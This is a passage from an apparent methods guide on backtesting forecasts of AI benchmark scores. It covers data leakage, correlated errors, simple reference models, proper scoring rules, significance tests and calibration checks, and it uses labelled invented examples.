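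A practical way to group benchmarks is by their rescaled frontier score at the origin, such as below 35% (before the midpoint), 35% to 65% (near it) and above 65% (after it). This score is available when the forecast is made, so a future forecaster can look up the matching group. Some benchmarks will be misplaced. For example, one with a true ceiling of 60% passes its midpoint at 30%, while still in the lowest group. The tester can add a second grouping based on midpoints fitted to the full histories, but only to explain the errors afterwards, since forecasters would not have had those midpoints. Tashman likewise recommends precisely described groups whose members resemble each other and differ from other groups, so that readers can judge where the results apply.

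### Closing the leaks

A leak is any way that information from after the origin can reach the forecast. Leaks nearly always make a method look better than it is.

Revised data are the most common way for later information to leak into a backtest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from finance. Enron drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. Benchmark scores change too, and composite measures are more prone to this. Epoch AI infers the difficulty of each benchmark in its capabilities index from all the results available, and may also revisit the two models that fix the index's scale. Later results can therefore change old models' scores.

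A new version of a test can change the apparent rate of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models under versions 1.0 and 1.1 of this measure. A doubling under the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase under the new one, although with so few models the estimate is rough. Forecasters can avoid this problem by saving dated copies of the data, using the copy from the forecast origin, and scoring each forecast on the version it was made for.

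Ceilings and prior assumptions can include information from after the forecast origin even when the scores do not, as with FrontierMath's revised error rate. Smoothing or rescaling the whole score history before splitting it also lets in later information, but this is harder to notice. Each value used in these steps should come from a document dated before the origin or from a calculation the tester repeats at each origin.

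The shape of the curve is harder to protect from hindsight. In Epoch AI's study of acceleration, the best curve on three of four measures used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for other models. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so a forecaster in January 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line. The curve's low error therefore can't show how well anyone would have forecast the change, though this doesn't undermine Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up. In a fair backtest, the tester picks the shape afresh at each origin from a fixed list, using only earlier data (by leave-future-out scores, for example). The list itself may reflect hindsight, so the tester should also leave data from the most recent period unused until every choice is final.

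Selecting benchmarks because they saturated makes even a good forecaster look bad. Suppose a forecaster gives each of twelve benchmarks a 50% chance of reaching 90%, and six do. A tester who keeps only those six sees 50% forecasts for events that all happened. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same mistake in retail, where checking forecasts only for the best- and worst-selling items creates a bias. Choosing benchmarks without using their later scores prevents this.

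The wording of the question can bring the bias back. In December 2026, the only settled answers to "will this benchmark reach 90% before 2030?" are yes, because a no can't be confirmed until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of one published set of forecasting questions. They suggest using only questions for which the tester could already confirm the answer, whichever it turned out to be. For benchmarks, that means questions whose deadlines have passed.

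Finally, the forecaster may already know the results. An analyst who remembers the jump in scores at the end of 2024 can hardly avoid choosing assumptions that allow for it. Using fixed code with written settings helps. A colleague can also remove the benchmarks' names and shift their dates before the analyst sees the data.

According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), instructing a language model to ignore later events fails because models cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from after the cut-off. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a little leaked knowledge can greatly improve a forecast's score. Suppose that, without leaked knowledge, a model gives a 40% chance that a benchmark score will pass 90%, and it does. The squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. If a vague memory of the result moves the forecast halfway to the truth,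 to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

Testers often look for memorisation by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found that this check gives false positives. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older of these questions, because models legitimately know more about the period near their cutoff. Measuring memorisation requires outside information, such as a comparable model that cannot have seen the answers. It is simpler to use only language models released before the origin. Paleka and colleagues note that stated cutoff dates and the date filters on web searches are less reliable than release dates. The tester should therefore turn web search off or restrict it to an archive saved before the origin.

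### Counting the evidence

Twelve benchmarks at four origins give 48 forecasts, but these are far from independent tests because the same few models set records on many benchmarks at once. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported scores of 87.5% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and 71.7% on a software engineering benchmark where its predecessor, o1, had scored 48.9%. On FrontierMath, o3 scored 25%, when no earlier model had passed 2%, according to 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?*. A forecaster who didn't anticipate that release would have been too low on all three benchmarks.

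The change also lasted. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Any method that extended the earlier trend was likely to forecast scores that were too low on most benchmarks for several origins in a row.

Different benchmarks also tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even when they covered different subjects. Krakauer found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. These correlations arise partly because newer models are better at almost everything, so they don't directly measure how much forecast errors move together, which the tester has to estimate from the stored errors.

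If n errors all have the same variance and every pair has correlation r, their average is as precise as that of n / (1 + (n - 1)r) independent errors. For twelve benchmarks with r = 0.5, that is 12/6.5, or about 1.8. Even if the four origins were independent of each other, the 48 forecasts would be only as informative as about seven independent ones. Longer horizons reduce the number further. A twelve-month forecast from January 2025 and another from July 2025 share half a year of outcomes, so a surprise in that period affects both errors.

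Resampling can show how much this matters. To resample by benchmark, the tester draws twelve benchmarks at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all four forecasts for each one drawn. To resample by period, the tester draws four origins the same way and keeps all twelve forecasts from each. After thousands of repetitions of either method, the spread of the average error shows how much the result depends on which benchmarks or periods were in the test.

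Suppose the average errors at the four origins are -9, -7, -1 and +1 points, where a minus sign means the forecasts were too low. The overall average is -4. At each origin, the benchmarks' errors have a standard deviation of 4 points around that origin's average, with no benchmark consistently better or worse than the rest.

| Method | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| Treat all 48 forecasts as independent | 0.8 points |
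| Resample by benchmark | 0.6 points |
| Resample by period | 2.1 points |

Resampling by benchmark understates the uncertainty here, because every benchmark went through the same four periods. It would be the right choice for estimating how the method would have done on other benchmarks in those years. Someone who wants to forecast 2027 needs to know how results vary between periods, so they should use the larger figure.

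Even that figure is unreliable, because four origins allow only 35 different samples, ignoring order. Leaving out one period at a time also helps. Without July 2024 the average error is -2.3 points, and without January 2026 it is -5.7. The forecasts were too low either way, but the size of the bias depends heavily on which half-years are in the test. Epoch AI ran a similar check, dropping single observations or consecutive blocks of 10% of the data to see whether a different curve would come out best.

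Farmer and Lafond used simulation to deal with overlapping forecasts. They generated many artificial copies of their data from the model they were testing, ran the full backtest on each copy, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range. A benchmark tester can do the same, but the simulation has to include releases that raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Otherwise the tester will count a single surprise like o3 as a dozen separate failures.

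When the tester compares two methods, each resample should keep together their errors for the same benchmark and forecast origin. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that two methods for forecasting technology costs usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Subtracting one method's error from the other's cancels much of this shared error, so a backtest may show which method is better more clearly than it shows how large either method's errors will be.

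## Comparing the growth curve with simpler models

Whether an average error of three points is good depends on how much the scores changed. It would be impressive on a benchmark that rose by forty points, but on one that rose by two, predicting no change would have been more accurate. The tester therefore runs simpler forecasting rules through the same backtest, with the same data, forecast origins and horizons, and compares their errors with the growth curve's.

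### The reference models

Suppose the forecast origin is mid-2025 and the benchmark is the invented one with a ceiling of 95%. The forecaster has four half-yearly scores (11.3%, 25.5%, 47.5% and 69.5%) and must predict the mid-2026 score, which will be 90.5%. In the formulas below, T is the origin, h is the horizon, and the tester estimates the intercept a and slope b by least squares.

| Reference model | Formula | Forecast for mid-2026 |
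|---|---|---|
| No change | y(T + h) = y(T) | 69.5% |
| Straight line in the score | y(t) = a + bt | 107%, capped at 100% |
| Straight line in log-odds | ln(y(t) / (100 - y(t))) = a + bt | 94.1% |
| Exponential | ln y(t) = a + bt | 261%, capped at 100% |

A growth curve would predict 90.5% exactly, but only because these scores lie on a logistic curve and contain no noise. With real data, a fitted line or curve may pass below the latest score and predict a fall, even though a frontier score cannot fall. The tester should raise any such forecast to the current frontier score, whether it comes from the growth curve or a simpler model.

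**No change** is an easy rule to beat while scores are climbing, since almost any forecast of a rise will be more accurate. It is much harder to beat over short horizons, or when scores have stalled or are near the ceiling.

If a growth curve forecasts better than a **straight line fitted to the scores**, its bend improved the forecast, and the forecaster was right to expect progress to speed up or slow down.

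The **straight line in log-odds** is the most informative simpler model to compare with the growth curve. It is a logistic curve with its ceiling fixed at 100%, so it also bends and levels off. The only difference is that the growth curve estimates its ceiling from the data, which gives it three parameters instead of two. If the growth curve doesn't forecast more accurately than the log-odds line, estimating the ceiling has not improved the forecasts.

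The **exponential** is a useful comparison only well before the midpoint, when a logistic curve is still growing almost exponentially. A growth curve that beats it there has correctly predicted a slowdown, which growth curves often fail to do. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded. Until the real midpoint arrived, the fitted midpoint tended to stay close to the date of the forecast, so the curves kept predicting that the slowdown was about to begin.

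The last reference model ignores the benchmark's own scores and uses **the typical time that earlier benchmarks took to saturate**:

predicted saturation date = release date + median time for earlier benchmarks

Suppose seven earlier benchmarks took 1, 1.5, 2.2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 5 years to reach 90%. The median is 2.5 years, so a benchmark released in mid-2023 would saturate at the start of 2026. If it still hasn't saturated by mid-2025, two years after release, the two fastest cases no longer apply. The median of the other five is 3 years, which moves the forecast to mid-2026. The calculation should also include earlier benchmarks that have not saturated yet, because leaving them out makes the typical time too short. Fitting a growth curve to the benchmark's own past scores is useful only if it predicts saturation more accurately than this rule.

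### Averaging the models

An equal-weight average of several forecasts is also a serious alternative to the growth curve. In the example, the average of no change, the capped straight line and the log-odds line is (69.5 + 100 + 94.1) / 3 = 87.9%. That is 2.6 points too low, while the three individual forecasts missed by 21.0, 9.5 and 3.6 points. Their errors partly cancelled because one forecast was too low and the other two were too high. An average won't always beat its best component, but its absolute error can't exceed the components' average absolute error.

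With a dozen short histories, replacing equal weights with weights based on each model's past accuracy would largely reward luck. The tester should also fix the list of models in advance, since trying many combinations and reporting the best one is another way of tuning on held-out data.

The forecaster can leave out the growth curve if adding it to the average forecast does not improve that average, even if the curve beats each simpler model individually. A growth curve that is less accurate than the log-odds line may still improve the average if it errs in the opposite direction.

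### Scoring points and distributions

For single-number forecasts, the mean absolute error is the simplest measure:

MAE = (1/n) × sum of |forecast - outcome|

Errors of 2, 3 and 7 points give an MAE of 4. Many studies instead report the root mean squared error (RMSE), which squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root. For the same three errors, the RMSE is 4.5, because squaring gives the 7-point miss more weight.

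Neither measure uses the probabilities stated in a forecast. The earlier forecast for the invented benchmark, based on four possible ceilings, gave possible mid-2026 scores of 84.8% (probability 0.15), 87.6% (0.25), 90.5% (0.40) and 95.3% (0.20). Suppose this time that the actual score is 88.0%.

The log score depends on the probability the forecast gave to what happened:

log score = -ln(probability of the outcome)

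A lower log score is better. Taken literally, the forecast gave zero probability to a score of 88.0%, because it listed only four exact values. To avoid this, the tester can use a smooth probability density or divide the scale into bands fixed in advance. With five-point bands, the forecast gave a 25% probability to scores between 85% and 90%, so its log score is -ln 0.25 = 1.39.

The log score penalizes false certainty severely. A forecaster who treated Krakauer's fitted ceiling of 92% on GPQA Diamond as certain would have given the later score of 94.6% a probability of zero, and the penalty would have been infinite. One such forecast makes the average infinite too, however good the others are. The log score also gives no credit for near misses. A forecaster who gave 25% to the right band would get 1.39 whether the other 75% went to neighboring bands or to scores below 50%.

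The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does give credit for near misses. Its formula is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) - I(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the score will be x or lower. I(x) is what a perfect forecast would have given, 0 below the actual score and 1 from there upwards. For the four-ceiling forecast, the integral is a sum of rectangles:

| Range of x | Width | F(x) | I(x) | Width × squared gap |
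|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84.8 to 87.6 | 2.8 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 87.6 to 88.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.064 |
| 88.0 to 90.5 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 90.5 to 95.3 | 4.8 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.192 |

The four-ceiling forecast's total CRPS is 1.22 points. A single-number forecast of 90.5% would have scored 2.5, because the CRPS of such a forecast equals its absolute error. A forecast that spread the probability evenly between 70% and 100% would have scored 2.8. The four-ceiling forecast did better than both because it was fairly narrow without being certain.

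The reference models also need ranges. Otherwise the growth curve may score better only because it has a distribution and they do not. A simple way to build a range for the no-change rule is to collect its errors on other benchmarks at the same horizon, using data from before the forecast origin, and add them to the current score. To average several distributions, the tester averages the probabilities assigned to each outcome.

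### Why the score must be proper

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. The log score and CRPS are both proper. The absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) isn't proper, though it may seem like an obvious alternative.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance that the frontier will pass 90%. The expected penalties for three possible statements are:

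| Stated probability | Absolute difference | Squared difference | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | infinite |

When forecasts are scored by absolute difference, a forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. A tester using this score would systematically prefer overconfident models, even if nobody was trying to cheat. The squared difference, usually called the Brier score, is proper and stays finite.

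Absolute error remains a sound measure for single-number forecasts, provided forecasters know which number to give. To minimize expected absolute error, a forecaster should give the median of their distribution; for squared error, they should give the mean. These can differ by several points when the distribution is skewed, so the tester should announce the measure before collecting forecasts.

### Skill

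Skill expresses the improvement over a reference model as a fraction:

skill = 1 - (model's score / reference's score)

The skill formula works for any score where lower is better and zero is perfect, such as MAE or CRPS. A skill of 0.25 means the model's average error is a quarter smaller than the reference's, and a negative skill means the reference did better. In the first section's example, the growth curve missed by 0.6 points and the no-change rule by 0.5, so the skill was 1 - 0.6/0.5 = -0.2.

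The tester should average the errors across benchmarks before taking their ratio. Suppose the no-change rule misses by 10 points on one benchmark and 0.1 on another that has stalled, while the growth curve misses by 4 and 1. The curve's skill is 0.6 on the first benchmark and -9 on the second, which average -4.2. Using the ratio of the average errors instead gives a skill of 0.50. This describes the result much better, because the growth curve's total error was about half that of the no-change rule.

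### A lead that rests on one benchmark

The table shows absolute errors, in points, for a growth curve and a log-odds line on eight invented benchmarks. All the forecasts have the same origin and horizon.

| Benchmark | Growth curve | Log-odds line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| B | 4.2 | 3.4 | +0.8 |
| C | 2.1 | 1.8 | +0.3 |
| D | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| E | 1.6 | 1.2 | +0.4 |
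| F | 3.7 | 3.1 | +0.6 |
| G | 2.8 | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| H | 4.0 | 16.0 | -12.0 |
| Average | 3.3 | 4.3 | -1.0 |

The growth curve did worse than the log-odds line on seven of the eight benchmarks. It did better on average, with a skill of 0.23, but without benchmark H its skill is -0.22. The median difference of +0.45 points also favours the log-odds line.

Excluding H as an outlier would be a mistake. Suppose it stalled at 62% because many of its questions were faulty. The log-odds line, with its ceiling of 100%, kept climbing, while the growth curve levelled off. Stalls like this are the reason for estimating a ceiling. On the other seven benchmarks, the extra parameter increased the error by an average of 0.57 points, and on H it reduced the error by 12. The growth curve is therefore the better choice on average if more than about one benchmark in 22 stalls this way. One of these eight did,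 but the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from 0.3% to 53%, so the tester needs more benchmarks or outside evidence about how often benchmarks stall.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Economists often use the Diebold-Mariano test to judge whether a difference in average error could be due to chance. It works on the paired differences, as in the last column above. If d is their average and n is their number, the statistic is

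DM = d / √(V/n)

V = g(0) + 2(g(1) + ... + g(h - 1))

Here g(0) is the variance of the differences, g(k) is the covariance between differences k origins apart, and h is the horizon measured in steps between origins. The formula includes the covariances because forecasts with overlapping horizons share part of their outcomes. In a large sample, a DM value below −1.96 or above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

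With few forecasts, the test finds significant differences too often. The usual correction, by the statisticians Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, multiplies DM by

√((n + 1 - 2h + h(h - 1)/n) / n)

and compares the result with a t distribution with n - 1 degrees of freedom, which has a stricter cutoff.

The eight benchmarks share a single origin, so they don't form a sequence over time. If the tester treats them as independent and sets h to 1, the corrected test is the same as an ordinary paired t-test. V is 17.3, the standard error is √(17.3/8) = 1.47 and DM is -1.0/1.47 = -0.68. The correction changes DM to -0.64, with a p-value of about 0.55. Benchmark H created the growth curve's lead, but it also made the differences so variable that the lead is far from significant.

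In a full backtest, the same surprises affect many benchmarks, so the tester should average the differences across benchmarks at each origin and apply the test to those averages. Twelve benchmarks and four origins then give n = 4 rather than 48. With half-yearly origins and a one-year horizon, h is 2 and the correction factor is 0.61. The cutoff for three degrees of freedom is 3.18, so the original DM would have to exceed 5.2. V also has to be estimated from only four numbers, and if the estimate is negative, the test can't be computed.

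The test has two further problems when applied to growth curves. First, it assumes that the average difference between the methods is stable over time, but a growth curve may forecast worse than the simpler model before the midpoint and better after it. Second, the log-odds line is a special case of the growth curve, so if the true ceiling is 100%, the two forecasts converge as the history grows, and the usual cutoffs may no longer apply.

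A non-significant result does not show that the methods are equally good. With four forecast origins, it is the most likely result even when one method is clearly better. The paired differences, the number of wins and the effect of dropping each benchmark are more useful than the p-value. Information criteria don't measure forecast accuracy either, because they are calculated only from the scores used to fit the models.

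### Growth curves outside AI

Market researchers have used growth curves for decades to forecast how fast people adopt new products. Meade and Islam (1995), in *Forecasting with growth curves*, compared 17 such models on 25 series of telephone ownership from 15 countries. They fitted each model to 20 years of data and tested it on the last 10 or 11. The simple logistic, a variant called the local logistic, and the Gompertz curve (which starts to slow at about 37% of its ceiling rather than half) did significantly better than more elaborate models such as the extended logistic and the flexible logistic. Because all 17 models were growth curves, the result doesn't show that any of them would beat a straight line.

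Hardie, Fader and Wisniewski (1998), in *An Empirical Comparison of New Product Trial Forecasting Models*, tested eight models, some without an S-shaped curve, on 19 data sets of first purchases of packaged consumer goods. Simple models of this kind forecast significantly better than complex ones. According to Krishnan, Feng and Jain (2023), in *Peak sales time prediction in new product sales*, the study fitted the models to the first 13 to 26 weeks of a 52-week period, and the complex models fitted those weeks better. Choosing by fit would therefore have favored the models that forecast worse.

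A straight line also did well in MacRae's (2018) thesis, *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, which tested four growth-curve models, inverted to describe decline, on 25 technologies going out of use. Over short horizons, a line through the last three data points matched or beat all four models. An average of the 25 declines, rescaled to a common height and length, was about as accurate as the two best growth curves. Using that average is similar to forecasting a benchmark's scores from the typical course of earlier benchmarks.

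The best model also depended on how much of the curve was visible. In 1993, Young compared growth-curve models by forecasting one and three steps ahead on series of roughly 15 points. According to Krishnan and colleagues' summary, the Bass model performed better when the data ended before sales had peaked. The Bass model assumes that some buyers act on their own while others copy earlier buyers, and its sales peak is the point where total adoption rises fastest. Young's result therefore concerns forecasts made before the midpoint, which is also the hardest stage for forecasting benchmark scores.

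Choosing the right curve from the data may be impossible at that stage. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, sorted 29 models into three classes by when growth starts to slow, and tested them on simulated data whose true model they knew. They found it easier to identify the right class than the best model. Sandberg and colleagues quote Meade and Islam's conclusion that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification". Meade and Islam also combined forecasts, and the combinations tended to beat the individual models in them. Krishnan and colleagues report that the weights depended on each model's fit and stability, so this result supports averaging in general, not equal weights specifically.

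Meade and Islam's later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), is more favourable to growth curves than the studies of short series. It concludes that simpler models tend to forecast better, but also that a growth curve with a fixed ceiling estimated from the data is hard to improve on. However, it largely compares that curve with other models of adoption.

The broadest review is Green and Armstrong (2015), *Simple versus complex forecasting*, which found 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in 32 papers. The evidence did not, on balance, favour complexity in any of the papers. This is a good reason to distrust a six-parameter curve, but it is less useful for choosing between a logistic and a straight line. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if decision-makers can easily understand it, and a three-parameter logistic might well meet that definition.

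One exception is Trappey and Wu (2008), *An evaluation of the time-varying extended logistic, simple logistic, and Gompertz models*. They held out the last five points of 22 series on electronic products and concluded that a logistic whose ceiling changes over time suited products with short histories better than the simple logistic or Gompertz curves. However, they fitted the two simpler curves by linear regression on transformed data, after choosing a ceiling by hand, but fitted the flexible curve directly to the data on the original scale. This better fitting method may account for some of the flexible curve's advantage.

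Adoption is also a loose analogy for AI progress, because it adds up many people's decisions and so tends to rise smoothly. Zhu and colleagues instead studied the performance of 25 technologies, using 804 technology-years of data. Their Step And Wait model predicted better than the Bass and Gompertz curves. It allows for jumps with pauses in between, which is roughly how a frontier score moves.

### Sigmoids of score against working time

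Sigmoids have done much better on a different kind of AI data, where the horizontal axis is how long an AI agent has worked on a task. ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, ran five models on 134 long tasks, three times each for 12 hours, and tracked the best score so far. Averaged over all the tasks, the scores followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

This is the logistic curve from the first section, with the logarithm of working time in place of the date. S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the working time at which the curve reaches half the ceiling, and β is the rate.

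The researchers fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest. For all five models, the RMSE was below one point and R², the share of variation the curve accounts for, was at least 0.997. They also fitted several curves to complete runs of 12, 28 and 72 hours. The sigmoid had an error of 0.390 points, three other S-shaped curves had errors between 0.398 and 0.404, and a straight line in log time had an error of 0.717. The S-shape clearly helped, but the choice of S-shaped formula hardly mattered. However, the errors on complete runs measure fit rather than forecast accuracy, and the straight line had one parameter fewer.

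Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, compared a logistic curve with a straight line in log time on held-out data. They used 71 tasks in ten categories from EdgeBench and a similar benchmark, AutoLab. On EdgeBench they fitted scores at 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours and predicted those at 10 and 12. On AutoLab they fitted scores from the first 60% of the time budget and predicted those at 80% and 100%. Both methods also used the models' results on 29 other benchmarks. The RMSE, averaged over the categories, was 2.50 points for the logistic and 2.83 for the straight line, a skill of about 0.11.

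The logistic did better in eight of the ten categories, so its lead is more robust than the one in the invented example. But one category, puzzles and challenges, accounts for about half of that lead, and without it the skill falls to 0.07. A paired t-test on the ten differences gives a p-value of about 0.07, and even that assumes the categories are independent, although many of the same models appear in several of them.

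The logistic in this comparison has a fixed ceiling of 100%. It is the log-odds line from the list of reference models, with log time on the horizontal axis, so its success doesn't show whether estimating a ceiling is useful. The logistic did worse than a forecast of no further change in one AutoLab category, system optimisation, with an error of 3.5 points against 1.7. Three of the four AI models in that category had made at least 91% of their observed gains by the end of the fitting period.

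The main version of Zheng and colleagues' growth curve, which condenses each model's 29 benchmark results into five numbers, had an average error of 2.31 points. The average error was 3.10 for the no-change rule and 2.52 for separate logistic curves for each model, which didn't use the other benchmarks. However, the researchers chose to use five numbers partly on the basis of the later scores. When they based that choice on early scores alone, the error was 2.43 or 2.49, depending on the procedure, only slightly lower than with the separate curves.

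In Zheng and colleagues' six EdgeBench categories, assuming that scores would stay at their 8-hour level gave an average error of only 2.2 points. ByteDance Seed's own EdgeBench test covered different tasks and time periods, but its forecast error of less than one point is less remarkable when there is so little change left to predict.

These curves are easier to extend than a benchmark history for three reasons. Each curve follows one model with the same tools and tasks, while a frontier score comes from different models over time and depends on when developers release them. The researchers can also measure the score as often as they like. Finally, the forecasts cover only a short distance on a logarithmic scale, since going from 6.5 to 12 hours multiplies the working time by 1.8.

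EdgeBench's individual tasks show long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional setbacks, and the sigmoid fits better when the researchers average more tasks together. A benchmark score is also an average over many questions, but a new model can raise results on hundreds of them on the same day, so averaging over questions doesn't smooth out the jumps. Combining many benchmarks into one index smooths out some of the differences between them, but a forecast of the index doesn't give a saturation date for any one benchmark.

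## Checking the calibration of predicted scores

Calibration needs a separate check, because a growth curve can beat every reference model in a backtest and still give ranges that are far too narrow. A good CRPS doesn't rule this out, since it combines accuracy, calibration and sharpness in one number. Predicted scores are easier to check than saturation dates, because every benchmark has a frontier score on the forecast date, but some benchmarks have not saturated yet.

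### What a predictive range must contain

Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2025 predicts that the score on the invented benchmark with a ceiling of 95% will be 69.5% in mid-2025. The actual score may differ for three reasons.

The parameters are uncertain because the forecaster estimates the ceiling, rate and midpoint from a few noisy scores. Sandberg and colleagues simulated this. They drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling from them. Over 500 repetitions the estimate averaged 0.88, even though they were fitting the right kind of curve, and they note that the uncertainty in any single run is far larger.

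**New models' scores scatter around the curve.** Even if the forecaster knew the curve exactly, the frontier score would usually be somewhat above or below it, because the frontier moves in jumps and each score includes some luck.

**The curve may have the wrong shape.** Sandberg and colleagues describe, for example, curves that grow exponentially to half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Four such curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, are identical until the lowest one starts to bend, so even perfect early data could not distinguish them. A forecaster who fits only logistic curves will still get an estimate of the ceiling, but with what the paper calls "spurious certainty".

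Suppose these three sources of error have standard deviations of 3, 4 and 5 points. If they are independent, their variances add, and the total standard deviation is √(9 + 16 + 25), or about 7.1 points. The table shows the effect of leaving some of them out, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

| Range includes | Stated 80% range | Outcomes inside 50% range | Inside 80% range | Inside 95% range |
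|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 65.7% to 73.3% | 23% | 41% | 59% |
| Parameters and scatter | 63.1% to 75.9% | 37% | 64% | 83% |
| All three | 60.4% to 78.6% | 50% | 80% | 95% |

The mistake in the first row is easy to make, because the confidence band that statistical software draws around a fitted curve usually reflects only uncertainty in the parameters. As more past scores are added, this band narrows but the scatter of scores around the curve stays the same, so the band contains a smaller share of new scores.

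A forecaster can account for all three sources of uncertainty by simulation. Each run picks an S-shaped formula from a list fixed in advance, draws parameters that are consistent with the data, calculates the score on the forecast date and adds a random deviation similar in size to past deviations. Results below the current frontier are raised to it, as before. The 10th and 90th percentiles of thousands of runs are the ends of the 80% range. The range still doesn't account for shapes that aren't on the list.

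### Coverage

The simplest check is to count how many outcomes fall inside the predicted ranges. Out of 20 forecasts, about 10 outcomes should fall inside the 50% ranges, 16 inside the 80% ranges and 19 inside the 95% ranges. The tester should check all three, because a method that estimates ordinary errors well but misjudges rare large ones will pass at 50% and fail at 95%.

The direction of the misses also matters. If eight outcomes fall outside their 80% ranges, four above and four below, the ranges are probably too narrow. If all eight fall above, the forecasts are too low, and it would be better to move the ranges up than to widen them.

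### The probability integral transform

Coverage checks only a few points of each forecast. The probability integral transform (PIT) uses the whole distribution. It is the probability that the forecast gave to a score at or below the one observed:

PIT = F(observed score)

Here F is the same function as in the CRPS formula. The earlier forecast with four possible ceilings gave a probability of 0.15 to a score of 84.8% and 0.25 to a score of 87.6%. Both scores are below the actual score of 88.0%, so the PIT is 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40.

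If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on. The PIT values are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. An outcome is inside the central 80% range when its PIT value is between 0.1 and 0.9, so the tester can also find the range's coverage by calculating the share of PIT values between those limits.

The tester sorts the PIT values into bins and looks at the shape of the histogram. With 20 forecasts and five bins, each bin should hold about four values. These are typical patterns:

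| Shape | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | no sign of a problem |
| U-shape | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | ranges too narrow |
| Hump | 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1 | ranges too wide |
| Upward slope | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | forecasts too low |
| Downward slope | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | forecasts too high |

Small differences between bin counts are weak evidence of miscalibration. Even if the forecasts are calibrated and independent, the count in each bin has a standard deviation of 1.8, so a bin with two or six values is not unusual.

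Frontier scores need one adjustment because they often don't change. Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance that no model will set a new record by the forecast date. If none does, the PIT is 0.30, and no outcome can produce a lower value. The usual solution is to replace the 0.30 with a random number between 0 and 0.30, which makes the histogram flat again for a calibrated forecaster. Coverage is also affected, because the bottom of the 80% range in this example is the current score. The range therefore includes every case where no record is set, and it should contain 90% of outcomes instead of 80%.

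*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* uses the probability integral transform (PIT) to check forecasts of technology costs. It rescales and pools the forecast errors from many technologies and time horizons, then compares the resulting PIT values with a uniform distribution.

### Separate results by horizon and part of the curve

Pooling can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose 48 forecasts fall equally into the three groups from the backtest, and 38 outcomes (79%) are inside their 80% ranges. The overall result looks excellent, but the groups may look like this:

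| Frontier score at the origin | Outcomes inside the 80% range |
|---|---|
| Below 35% | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| 35% to 65% | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Above 65% | 15 of 16 (94%) |

The predicted ranges seem too narrow for forecasts made before the curve's midpoint, where the ceiling is hardest to estimate, and perhaps too wide for those made near the top. Forecasts for a new benchmark would fall in the first group, which is the worst calibrated.

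Coverage, like average error, should be reported separately for each horizon. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared models that predicted cumulative deaths in many countries. For forecasts released in October 2020, the median error rose from 1.0% after one week to 26.9% after twelve. If a method's ranges widen too slowly, they could be too wide at one week and too narrow at twelve, and their average coverage might still be 80%.

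Pooling can also make a histogram misleading. If forecasts are too low before the midpoint and too high after it, the first group fills the bins on the right and the second fills those on the left. The combined histogram is U-shaped, as it would be if the forecast ranges were too narrow. Widening the ranges would improve coverage without correcting the bias in either group.

### How little twenty forecasts can show

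Suppose 12 of 20 outcomes fall inside their 80% ranges, when the tester expected 16. If the outcomes are independent, a calibrated forecaster would have only a 0.03 chance of getting 12 or fewer inside the ranges, under the binomial distribution. That looks like fairly strong evidence of overconfidence.

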